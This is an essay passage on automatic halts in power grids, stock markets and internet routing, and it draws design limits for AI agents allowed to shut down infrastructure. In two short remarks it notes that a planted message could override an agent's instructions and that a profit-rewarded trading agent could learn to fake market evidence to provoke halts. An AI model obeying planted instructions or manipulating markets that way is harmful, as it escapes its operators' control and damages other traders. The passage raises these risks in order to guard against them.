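Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays and some zone 2 relays in Michigan tripped another thirteen important lines. Engineers had set those zone 2 relays to reach more than 200 percent past their own lines with no deliberate delay. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had gone offline. An estimated 50 million people lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

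All of these relays operated according to their settings. The final report calls them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the spread. They were on different lines, but they all applied the same rule to the same overload as it moved from line to line. Identical detectors have the same weakness because they share errors.

The Task Force also considered what would have happened without those trips. An overloaded line heats up and sags, but may take 20 to 30 minutes to touch something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The grid was still settling after each loss until about 16:10:38, so slower relays might have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to shed load, which those in Ohio had not done. Nobody can calculate how long the lines would have lasted, since that depends on wind and the ground clearance of every span. The investigators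 were nonetheless certain that the relays, though they did not cause the blackout, greatly expanded it.

Tripping lines can also help contain a cascade. Later trips cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid, and the disturbance spread no further. Most of New England kept its power because the part of the grid still connected to it had enough generation for its customers. The outcome depended on where the lines were cut and whether the grid on each side could keep running, and distance relays take neither into account.

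North American regulators later restricted settings that let heavy loads trip lines. NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) gives owners thirteen ways to show that their relays leave enough room for heavy loads. One is to set the relay so that it doesn't operate at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, with the voltage at 85 percent of normal. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the standard in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*.

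If the imaginary line is rated at 2,000 amperes, its relay can no longer trip the line at 3,000 amperes and 169 kilovolts, which is about 56 ohms. A reach of 80 ohms fails this test, at least for currents with the phase angle of a load. A reach of 55 ohms passes, and the load that looked like 72 ohms no longer trips the line. In exchange, a simple relay would provide no backup for a real fault 70 ohms away, so the rule favors security over dependability.

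### Shedding load in steps

Unlike distance relays, which disconnect equipment, load shedding disconnects customers, usually when the grid's frequency falls. Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes from the generators' energy of rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, a relay in any substation can detect a national shortage without receiving any message.

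In Great Britain, the normal frequency is 50 hertz and the grid operator has to keep it between 49.5 and 50.5. As the frequency falls further, relays in the local distribution networks disconnect customers in nine stages, up to about 60 percent of demand. National Grid ESO, which then operated the national system, explained to the public that each regional company decides in advance which customers to disconnect at each stage.

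On 9 August 2019, the first of these stages operated. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C)'s *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry, reports that lightning struck a transmission line at 16:52. Within moments, a large offshore wind farm lost most of its output, a steam turbine at a gas-fired power station stopped, and many small generators disconnected. The operator had enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single source at the time, 1,000 megawatts. The actual loss was bigger, but the reserve still stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz. Then a gas turbine at the same power station stopped, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz.

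At that point, the relays cut off about 900 megawatts of demand, or more than a million customers. The frequency had recovered to 48.9 Hz when the station's second gas turbine shut down, and the control room called up another 1,240 megawatts of power. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes of the lightning strike, and every disconnected customer had power again within 45 minutes. *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, suggests that the scheme could be said to have saved the system from complete collapse. That seems fair, although we can't know what would have happened without it.

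The first stage of relays should have disconnected about 5 percent of national demand, but it disconnected 4 percent. Because of a wrong setting, one company in Scotland disconnected 22 megawatts that should have stayed connected until the frequency fell to 48.5 hertz. More seriously, simulations suggest that the grid lost about 550 megawatts of small generators at around the same moment, most likely because they were on the same local circuits as the disconnected customers. If that is right, shedding 900 megawatts of demand improved the balance between supply and demand by only about 350 megawatts. The scheme was designed when power flowed one way, from large power stations to homes. As people install solar panels, it disconnects more generation along with the demand.

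The worst disruption was on the railways, and load shedding caused little of it. Twenty-nine trains of two related types shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49.0 hertz, just before the relays began to cut off customers. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains that Siemens, the manufacturer, had programmed these trains to shut down at that frequency. Most other trains kept running through the dip. Drivers restarted seven of the 29, but the other 22 had newer software and could not be restarted until a technician with a laptop visited each one. Operators cancelled 371 services.

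Each train followed its own rule and stopped only itself, but together they blocked some of the busiest lines into London. Most faults that cause such a lock-out arise inside one train, but a fall in grid frequency affects every train at once, and trains with the same software respond in the same way. The regulator concluded that the collective shutdown followed from the design but that nobody had explicitly intended it.

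Stepped load shedding also fails when the gap between supply and demand is too large. In the 2003 blackout, relays around Cleveland shed about 1,750 megawatts in about eleven seconds, and the frequency kept falling. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a similar failure. After a wire broke and generation dropped unexpectedly, part of the Czech grid separated from the rest with far too little generation for its load. Load shedding operated, but the area collapsed immediately.

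### Iberia, where shedding load was the wrong remedy

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official findings, describes it as the first European blackout caused by voltage that was too high. Load shedding worked more or less as designed but could not prevent the blackout, because the emergency was not mainly a shortage of power.

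Voltage on a transmission grid depends heavily on reactive power, rising when equipment produces it and falling when equipment absorbs it. Long lines produce reactive power, especially when they carry little power. That morning, power had been swinging back and forth between regions. Operators damped these oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, but this also raised the voltage.

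Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Shortly after 12:32, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 megawatts in less than a minute. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this alone removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand, and only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use.

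Then generators began to disconnect to protect their equipment. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of absorption, and the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. Each trip protected one plant but raised the voltage at the others. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

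Some of the plants may have had little choice. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, and that generators were entitled to switch off at 435 or 440. That left almost no margin. Other plants seem to have disconnected too early. At Granada, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts just before the trip, well inside the limit. The relay responded to the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where the control room generally doesn't monitor it. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

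With so much generation gone, the frequency fell. When it reached 48 hertz, the relays started disconnecting consumers, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain*. Disconnecting consumers helps when power is short, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, so they absorb less reactive power and the voltage rises. The Spanish government's investigation concluded that load shedding may have contributed to the voltage surge, as Enlit, a trade publication, reported. Load shedding can't have started the cascade, since the three big generator trips came before the frequency collapsed. It is hard to tell whether it made much difference after that. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that load shedding on the transmission network activated correctly. ENTSO-E agrees that the defence plans activated but says they could not stop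 an overvoltage blackout. It wants Europe's operators to redesign those plans to deal with fast changes in voltage.

According to Albustami and Taha, the final report also concludes that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have limited the rise. An AI agent fast enough to act in that time would have needed permission to connect reactors or change the settings of such equipment. If it had been allowed only to disconnect things, acting could have made the emergency worse. Whoever authorizes an agent to shut down infrastructure should therefore check whether it can also use gentler measures, and require it to try those first whenever there is time.

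### Five limits on an agent's halt

*The smallest area that is enough.* A distance relay's delays ensure that the nearest breaker acts first. An agent can do better by comparing many possible cuts and picking the least harmful one that is likely to work. It should estimate each cut's chance of working, not just minimise the number of customers affected. Around Cleveland and in the Czech Republic, the cut was too small to close the gap, so customers lost power without the benefit that would have justified it.

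An agent should shut infrastructure down in steps, measuring the result of each before deciding on the next. In 2019, Britain's relays disconnected about 4 percent of demand, the frequency began to recover, and the other eight stages were not needed. An agent that has misread the situation can discover this after the first step, which protects against a false halt. Measuring also reveals surprises, such as the small generators that went offline that year. An agent that can't measure and act again in time for the emergency needs a larger first step, which its designers should choose by simulation.

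*A cap on disconnection.* No single order should be able to disconnect more than a set amount, however certain the agent is. Grid operators already prepare for the sudden loss of a large source or a large block of demand. If the cap is below the loss of demand that the grid can absorb, the grid should survive even a completely mistaken order. The cap also has to limit the total over a period, or an agent could black out a city with twenty small orders. And it has to cover all agents together. In 2003, each relay tripped one line, and in 2019, each train stopped only itself, so a limit on individual devices would have prevented neither outcome. A shared counter could enforce the total, but it would have to keep working when communications fail. One simple solution is to divide the cap among the agents beforehand, so that each can use its share while cut off from the rest.

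*An agent should have no authority outside its zone.* The Michigan relays that reached far past their own lines were meant to provide backup, but they helped to spread the blackout. An agent in charge of one district should be able to read data from the whole grid, because it needs that data to judge the effects of a cut, but its credentials should not work on breakers outside the district. Instructing it to leave those breakers alone isn't enough, because a planted message could override the instruction.

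*A check on the whole system.* Every protective trip in Spain made sense for the plant concerned, but there was no check on how each disconnection would affect relays elsewhere on the grid. Albustami and Taha have built such a check for this kind of cascade. For each possible event, such as a generator trip, a switched line or a disconnected block of load, their program calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time in which that relay might trip. It then predicts which relays would trip next and searches for a fast adjustment of reactive power that would prevent it. In simulations on four standard test grids and a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that caused a further trip in that time and never classified a plant as safe that then tripped.

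This goes further than the safety gates that check line and generator limits, because it includes the automatic reactions of other people's equipment. But it deals only with overvoltage and needs data about relays that operators often lack. Spain's operator, for instance, had limited information about generators under one megawatt. The program reports when the data are too poor to support a conclusion, but someone still has to decide what an agent should do in that case. A sensible test compares the likely results of halting and of doing nothing, and requires stronger evidence of an emergency when the effects are less certain.

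A computer can run these calculations before an emergency, updating them every few minutes for the current state of the grid, and give the agent a list of cuts that are safe to order. The agent can then act almost as quickly as a relay with fixed settings. The list becomes unreliable when the grid changes abruptly, so it should expire after a short time or after any large disturbance.

### Can narrow agents stop a wide failure?

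One objection to these limits is that they stop the agent from doing enough when it matters most. An agent confined to one district and a few percent of demand can't save a grid that is failing across half a continent. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that in the Iberian blackout the voltage trouble stayed mostly in Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance travelled across the whole continental grid. A problem that spreads that far within seconds seems to call for an agent with equally wide authority.

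But Britain's response in 2019 was national, and no single device triggered it. Each relay measured the same frequency and controlled only its local circuits, in stages that engineers had agreed in advance. Many agents with small zones could respond to a common signal in the same way, provided that someone has planned their combined effect. One compromised agent could then disconnect only its own share. This arrangement gives less protection against a forged signal or a flaw in a model that all the agents use, which is another reason to cap the total they can disconnect.

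Large failures also often begin as small ones. Modelling by the Task Force indicates that if north-east Ohio had had automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, it might have acted by 16:09:06 and removed enough load to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the cascade. This local halt would have come before most of the affected region had any sign of trouble. ENTSO-E likewise describes the Iberian blackout as a local issue that escalated very quickly, although the useful local action there was to control the voltage, not to disconnect customers.

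The objection is still partly right, because local measures will not be enough in some emergencies, and an agent that has used up its allowance will then have to stop while the grid gets worse. Operators can reduce that risk by keeping the later stages of load shedding in simple relays, which need no agent, and by letting a separate authority with independent evidence approve a larger cut. Giving one agent control of the whole grid would avoid the problem, but a single false halt could then cause a national blackout. Britain's relays can shed 60 percent of demand, but this is spread over nine stages and thousands of local circuits, so only a real and continuing fall in frequency, or a great many simultaneous errors, would disconnect it all.

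## How traders react to a halt: lessons from market circuit breakers

If investors expect an exchange to halt trading, some will sell while they still can, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Electricity customers, by contrast, don't draw more power because a relay is about to disconnect them. An agent that can halt a market therefore has to allow for how traders will behave when they expect a halt.

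### How a market circuit breaker works

A market circuit breaker needs a reference price, one or more trigger levels, a pause length and a way to restart trading. Under the American rule, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). Neither trigger operates in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

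South Korea halts share trading when its main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8, 15 or 20 percent. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the first two triggers stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction before normal trading resumes. The fall has to last a full minute, so a momentary dip doesn't cause a halt. Kim (2026), in *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers*, a master's thesis on the Korean market, writes that the 8 and 15 percent triggers stop applying 40 minutes before the close. Trading in index futures stops along with the shares, because investors could otherwise keep selling the futures and the fall would continue there.

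The auction is meant to give buyers time to arrive. In normal trading, an order goes through as soon as it finds a match, so one big sale can use up the few buyers available and push the price down sharply within seconds. In an auction, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes, finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and carries out all the trades at that price.

Exchanges also control price moves in single stocks. In the United States, the Limit Up-Limit Down system keeps trades in a stock within a price band. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, describes a similar device in Hong Kong. When a major stock is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a set band for the next five minutes. Interruptions of single stocks can be routine. The Korean exchange ordered a record 29,357 of them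 on the KOSPI market in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). A kill switch is narrower still, since it cancels only one firm's orders. An agent with access to these tools could often avoid closing the whole exchange.

### Arguments for and against stopping a market

The main argument for a halt is that it gives people time. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that brokers can use this time to reach their clients and get new instructions or more *margin*, the cash that investors must put up against borrowed money. A halt can therefore prevent sales that brokers would make only because a client's cash hasn't arrived yet.

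Investors can also use a halt to find out why prices are falling. The Dow Jones index lost more than 20 percent on Black Monday in October 1987, and the economist Hui Chen says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were clear signs the market wasn't working properly. American regulators introduced the first circuit breaker the following year.

A pause may also stop a *run*. Depositors run on a bank when each expects the others to withdraw first, and shareholders can rush to sell for the same reason. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) call the circuit breaker the standard regulatory tool against runs in securities markets, but add that it is "ill-understood and understudied".

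The main argument against halts is that they stop many people who have good reasons to trade during a crash. Halts also interrupt price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what a share is worth. According to Lee, the United States scrapped its "sidecar", a safeguard that suspends only computerised program trading, for this reason in 1999. Korea still has one, which lasts five minutes and takes effect when index futures have moved by 5 percent for a minute. Critics of the Korean sidecar say that orders pile up during the suspension and flood in afterwards.

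*Critical Market Crashes* also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence because these countries differed from others in many ways, but it shows that a strict breaker does not always prevent a crash.

A pause may help when prices are falling because buyers or information are missing, since both may arrive within 15 minutes. If prices are falling because the market is responding correctly to terrible news, the pause only delays the fall.

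### The magnet effect

Economists call it the *magnet effect* when a trigger draws prices towards it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) gives the usual explanation. Traders fear being stuck with shares they can't sell, so they place aggressive orders at poor prices to get out in time. Their selling brings the price closer to the trigger, which gives other traders more reason to hurry.

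Chen and colleagues show that this can happen even if nobody panics, using a model of a market that otherwise works perfectly. The market has one stock, which pays a single uncertain amount at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how much it will pay. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares and adjust their holdings as news arrives. The price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth.

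With a circuit breaker, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to a set level. Optimists who have borrowed then can't sell if the news gets worse, and they could end up owing more than their shares are worth. Investors in the model never accept a risk of losing everything, so the optimists must sell shares to pay off their debts before the market closes. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a price that matches their own view.

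Suppose, for illustration, that bad news leaves the optimists valuing the stock at 96 and the pessimists at 86. If the optimists have 80 percent of the wealth, the price is 94 while trading can continue, but it has to fall by 8, to 86, if the market is about to close. If each group has half the wealth, the price starts at 91 and falls by only 5. The breaker therefore disturbs prices more when the pessimists have less of the money, which surprised Chen and colleagues.

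The optimists reduce their borrowing as the trigger gets closer, so the price falls and becomes more volatile before any halt. When the price is far from the trigger, the breaker barely changes the chance of reaching it. When the price is closer, the breaker raises that chance, but this effect fades once the price is so near that it would almost certainly have reached the trigger anyway.

Price data from periods without a breaker don't include this extra selling. Regulators who use such data to choose a trigger can badly underestimate how often it will trip, and may set it too tight. Designers of an agent that can halt infrastructure would have the same problem if they tested it on data from before it had that authority.

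In the model, a tighter trigger makes very large daily price ranges rarer because the market closes before they can develop. But it also makes medium-sized ranges more common and raises volatility on a typical day. People can therefore disagree about whether a breaker works, depending on whether they judge it by the worst days or by volatility.

Because the model starts from a market without flaws, it leaves out most of the problems that a breaker is supposed to solve. Its breaker also closes the market for the rest of the day, which is much harsher than a 15-minute pause. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), concludes that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risks, which a halt prevents, or to speculate irrationally.

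### How strong is the pull?

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from its nearest trigger. Vereckey reports that as the market approached the trigger, prices swung more, downward moves became more likely and trading volume rose. Volatility rose most steeply close to the trigger. This fits the model, but markets are usually turbulent after a big fall, with or without a breaker.

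Kim ran a similar test on minute-by-minute prices of Korean index futures from 2016 to 2025. For each percentage point closer to the trigger, the odds that the price would fall in the next minute rose by about 2.2 percent on the KOSPI 200 and 2.7 percent on the KOSDAQ 150, which tracks a smaller and less liquid market. These effects are modest. On the KOSPI 200, a 50 percent chance of a fall at eight percentage points from the trigger would rise to about 54 percent at one percentage point. In the last percentage point, volatility appeared to jump on the KOSDAQ 150 but not on the KOSPI 200, so the problem may be worse where buyers are scarce.

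Kim also found that the average return over the next minute was slightly higher near the trigger. If the trigger simply pulled prices down like a magnet, returns there would be lower. Chen's model can explain the higher returns, because fear of a closure makes shares too cheap and those who buy them earn a premium.

Other studies disagree with each other. Kim cites a review of 33 studies published between 1997 and 2019, of which 21 supported a magnet effect. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus, and mentions a study of Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back from the limit. The 2018 paper on Chinese stocks reports a cooling-off effect. Many of these studies concern price limits on single stocks, where trading can often continue at the limit, so they are weaker evidence about full trading halts.

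The triggers' cutoff times allow a cleaner test. Korea's 8 percent trigger switches off at 2:50 p.m., and America's 7 percent trigger at 3:25 p.m. If fear of a halt causes the extra selling, a market just short of the trigger should behave differently before and after those times. But markets are rarely that close to a trigger around the cutoff, and Kim left the last 40 minutes of each day out of the analysis.

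### China and the United States

The magnet effect looks most plausible in China. After a turbulent 2015, the regulator introduced a breaker for the CSI 300 index that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. On the breaker's first day, 4 January 2016, the index hit the first trigger, then fell to the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

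Chen argues that a 5 percent trigger was too tight for the Chinese market, which normally swings more than the American one. Kim cites a study by Jian and colleagues that found Chinese index futures prices jumped more often near the trigger, but found no significant rise in ordinary volatility. Without a breaker, the market might still have fallen by 7 percent, but investors could have kept trading.

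Something similar happened in New York on 27 October 1997, when the triggers were still set in points on the Dow Jones index. A fall of 350 points, or 4.54 percent, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the fall had reached 550 points and the market closed early. The market stabilised the next day. Regulators later switched to percentages and required larger falls to trigger a halt.

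| Breaker | Fall that first pauses trading | Next trigger | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| United States today | 7% | 13% | 6 points |
| South Korea today | 8% | 15% | 7 points |

When trading resumed after the first halt in 1997 and 2016, traders knew that a further fall of two or three percentage points would close the market. A drawback of acting in steps is that people can rush to escape the next one. Stepped load shedding worked in Britain in 2019 partly because electricity customers can't do this. An agent in charge of a market needs to set the steps far enough apart that the first doesn't set off a rush to sell before the second.

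The wider American triggers had their first real test in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 7 percent trigger halted trading four times in ten days, and the index never reached the 13 percent trigger. Vereckey reports that Chen found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

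The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reached a more favorable conclusion from detailed trading data for the same four days. It found that returns stabilized on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). The two findings are compatible, because prices might also have calmed down without a pause, and nobody can observe those days without the breaker.

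### Korea's ten halts in 2026

Korea has since had many more halts. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) reports that the KOSPI breaker had tripped 13 times by 13 July, seven of them in 2026. It tripped again on 28 and 29 July. The tenth halt of the year came at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

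Prices sometimes kept falling after a halt and sometimes recovered. On 28 July, the KOSPI was down about 8 percent when trading stopped and ended the day down 10.84 percent, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026). After the 7 July halt, the index recovered to close 4.9 percent down, then lost another 5.4 percent the next day. The index rose on the next trading day after nine of the breaker's first 12 halts.

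None of this shows whether the breaker works. The ten halts could have happened because the trigger attracts prices, or just because 2026 has been unusually turbulent. There were certainly other causes. Herald Economy's *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) links the first four halts to the US-Iran crisis, a jump in oil prices, fears of higher US interest rates and a sell-off in US technology shares.

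Financial News points to leveraged funds as another possible cause. Funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two biggest chipmakers in the index, began trading at the end of May, and five of the first seven halts came after that. A fund that promises twice a stock's daily return has to sell after a fall. If it has 100 of its investors' money and holds 200 of stock, an 8 percent fall leaves it with 84 of investors' money and 184 of stock. To hold twice its investors' money again, it needs 168 of stock, so it sells 16. Such sales deepen a fall whether or not there is a breaker.

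Rises the next day don't prove that the halts worked either, because markets may bounce back after a very bad day anyway. Kim's data end in May 2025, before any of these halts. Researchers could compare days when the index stayed below the trigger for slightly less than the required minute with days when it stayed there just long enough. Those days should otherwise be similar, but with so few cases the answer would remain uncertain for years.

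### What traders would do about an agent

Traders can arrange their orders around a published trigger, just as investors facing a known price limit place orders exactly at the limit (*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, 2023). If an AI agent decided when to call a halt, traders would have to guess how likely it was to act, and their guesses would still affect prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models this feedback for ordinary breakers, where the price and the probability that investors assign to a halt affect each other.

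To see how uncertainty about a halt affects prices, suppose that traders push the market down by an extra 1.5 percentage points when they are sure a halt is coming, and by half as much when they are half sure. One market has a published trigger at a fall of 8 percent. In another, an agent decides, and traders believe the chance of a halt rises steadily from zero at a fall of 6 percent to 100 percent at a fall of 9 percent.

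| Fall that the news alone would cause | Published trigger at 8% | Agent with no published trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | No halt | 20% chance of a halt |
| 7% | A halt if traders expect one, otherwise none | 67% chance of a halt |
| 8% | Halt | Halt |

With the published trigger, news that justifies a 7 percent fall causes no further fall if traders stay calm. If they expect a halt, their selling takes the market past 8 percent and causes the halt. With the agent, the market settles at a fall of 8 percent, with seven points due to the news and one due to a two-thirds chance of a halt. The agent removes the point at which all traders have a reason to sell at once, but it causes some extra selling even after milder news that would have been harmless with the published trigger.

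The formula for deciding when to halt includes only the harm from halting wrongly and from failing to halt. In a market, giving an agent the authority to halt also does harm whenever traders think the agent might use it, because their extra selling is harmful even if no halt follows.

An agent's threshold for halting trading won't stay secret for long, because traders can learn from each decision to halt or continue. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can buy access to, they could also test it on thousands of imaginary crashes to see when it recommends a halt. Designers should assume that well-funded traders will eventually predict the agent better than the public can, an unfairness that a published rule avoids.

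Some traders might try to provoke a halt. Someone who has bet on a further fall could sell heavily when the index is 7.8 percent down, trip the breaker, and profit if prices reopen lower. To provoke an agent, the same trader would have to fake the evidence it relies on, for instance by cancelling buy orders so that the market looks short of buyers. A trading agent rewarded for profit could learn to do this without anyone intending it. The Bank of England's 2025 report on AI in finance raises a similar concern, that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The evidence on circuit breakers comes from ordinary markets with fixed rules, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

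### Would judgment be better than a fixed rule?

There is a good case for letting an agent use judgment. Chen told Vereckey that basing a breaker on prices alone is "probably not a great idea" and that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading. An agent could check whether buyers have disappeared, whether prices in linked markets are still consistent, and whether borrowers are being forced to sell. If Chen is right about March 2020, an agent that made these checks would have left the market open on all four occasions. It could also distinguish a mistaken order from bad news, which it couldn't do from the price alone.

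The argument against letting an agent use its own judgment is that it may be reacting to disorder it has caused. Kim found that the gap between buying and selling prices on the KOSDAQ 150 tended to widen as the trigger got closer. An agent would read the wider gap as a sign of dysfunction and become more likely to halt trading, even though fear of a halt might have widened it. A fixed rule leaves less room for this error. Under a fixed rule, investors also know that the exchange didn't halt trading to help a favored firm.

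A compromise is to keep the published trigger and give the agent only the power to cancel a halt when there is strong evidence that the market is working. This would reduce the magnet effect, since reaching the trigger would no longer guarantee a halt. In the example above, fearful selling pushes the market to the published trigger if news justifies a fall of 6.5 percent. If traders think the agent will cancel half of all halts, the news has to justify a fall of at least 7.25 percent. Letting the agent order extra halts before the trigger would have the opposite effect, because traders would start worrying sooner.

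This arrangement creates a risk of missed halts. To limit it, the halt should go ahead whenever the agent is unsure, fails to respond, or has only evidence that traders can easily fake. Korea's rule already leaves a minute in which the agent could decide, because trading stops only after the index has stayed below the trigger for that long.

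## Restoring service: lessons from computer networks

Korea's market circuit breaker has a set procedure for reopening, a ten-minute auction. Operators of computer networks have sometimes had to work out how to restore service during the outage itself, and restoring it has taken them longer than fixing the original fault. The safety of a halt depends on how well it can be reversed, because even a small mistake becomes serious if nobody can undo it. AI agents are starting to share this work. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that they are changing how technical teams direct the response to an outage and helping small teams find the cause.

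### How a router cuts off an unstable route

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers announce to neighbouring routers which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a link keeps failing and recovering, the route across it *flaps*, meaning that a router repeatedly withdraws and re-announces it, and routers all over the world have to process each change. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006) reports that this work sometimes crashed routers in the early 1990s. Engineers responded in 1993 with *route flap damping*, a very small halt that a machine both orders and ends. A router ignores a route that changes too often and uses it again once it has been stable for a while.

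The router keeps a penalty score for each route it receives from each neighbour. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, list the defaults for Cisco routers. A withdrawal adds 1,000 to the score, and a change of path adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and restores it once the score falls below 750 or 60 minutes have passed, whichever comes first.

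A score of *P* takes 15 × log₂(*P*/750) minutes to fall to the restart level of 750. A score of 3,000 must halve twice, which takes 30 minutes. If a neighbour withdraws a route three times at two-minute intervals, the score reaches only about 2,740, because the earlier penalties have shrunk a little. The route then stays cut off for just over 28 minutes.

The gap between the two levels keeps the router from repeatedly cutting off and restoring the same route. With a single level of 2,000, the route would come back after about seven minutes, and the next withdrawal would raise its score to 3,000, so the router would cut it off again. With a restart level of 750, one more withdrawal raises the score only to 1,750, so the route stays in use.

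### One failure that looked like many

*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), the original standard, aimed to reduce the load on routers without slowing the recovery of well-behaved routes. Mao and colleagues showed that damping could fail to meet this aim after a single flap.

When a network withdraws a route, the withdrawal doesn't indicate that the destination is unreachable, so each neighbour tries the next-best path it has received. That path often runs through another neighbour that has just lost the route too, so the first neighbour soon has to announce a different one. In one example with five fully connected networks, a single withdrawal at the source caused a router outside the group to receive three changes of path and then a withdrawal. The penalties, 500 for each change and 1,000 for the withdrawal, came to slightly less than 2,500 after decay, which was enough for the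 router to cut the route off. It didn't use the route again for at least 15 minutes after the source recovered. With the settings that RIPE, a forum of European network operators, then recommended, the wait could last an hour.

Restoring routes caused further delays. Routers release a route at different times, and each release produces announcements that routers further away may count as new changes, which restarts their timers. Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. After a single flap, wrongly cutting off the route accounted for only 30 percent of the delay, and the interaction between timers also contributed.

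By 2006, routers were powerful enough to handle most flapping. Smith and Panigl cited a case in which one withdrawal had become 41 routing events a few networks away, and wrote that "the cure has become worse than the disease". They advised operators not to use damping.

Damping came back with a higher cut-off. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported that 3 percent of routes caused 36 percent of all updates, so a router could save a lot of work by ignoring only the routes that caused the most updates. It recommended a cut-off of at least 6,000. The first three columns of the table come from its data, and the last is calculated from the 15-minute half-life.

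| Cut-off level | Routes cut off at some point | Reduction in updates | Time to fall from the cut-off to 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% | 36 minutes |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% | 45 minutes |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% | 60 minutes |

Raising the cut-off threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares about six routes in seven and keeps 40 percent of the benefit. But the restart threshold stays at 750, so the routes that still get cut off stay off for at least 45 minutes. Designers who raise only the cut-off threshold therefore make halts less frequent but longer.

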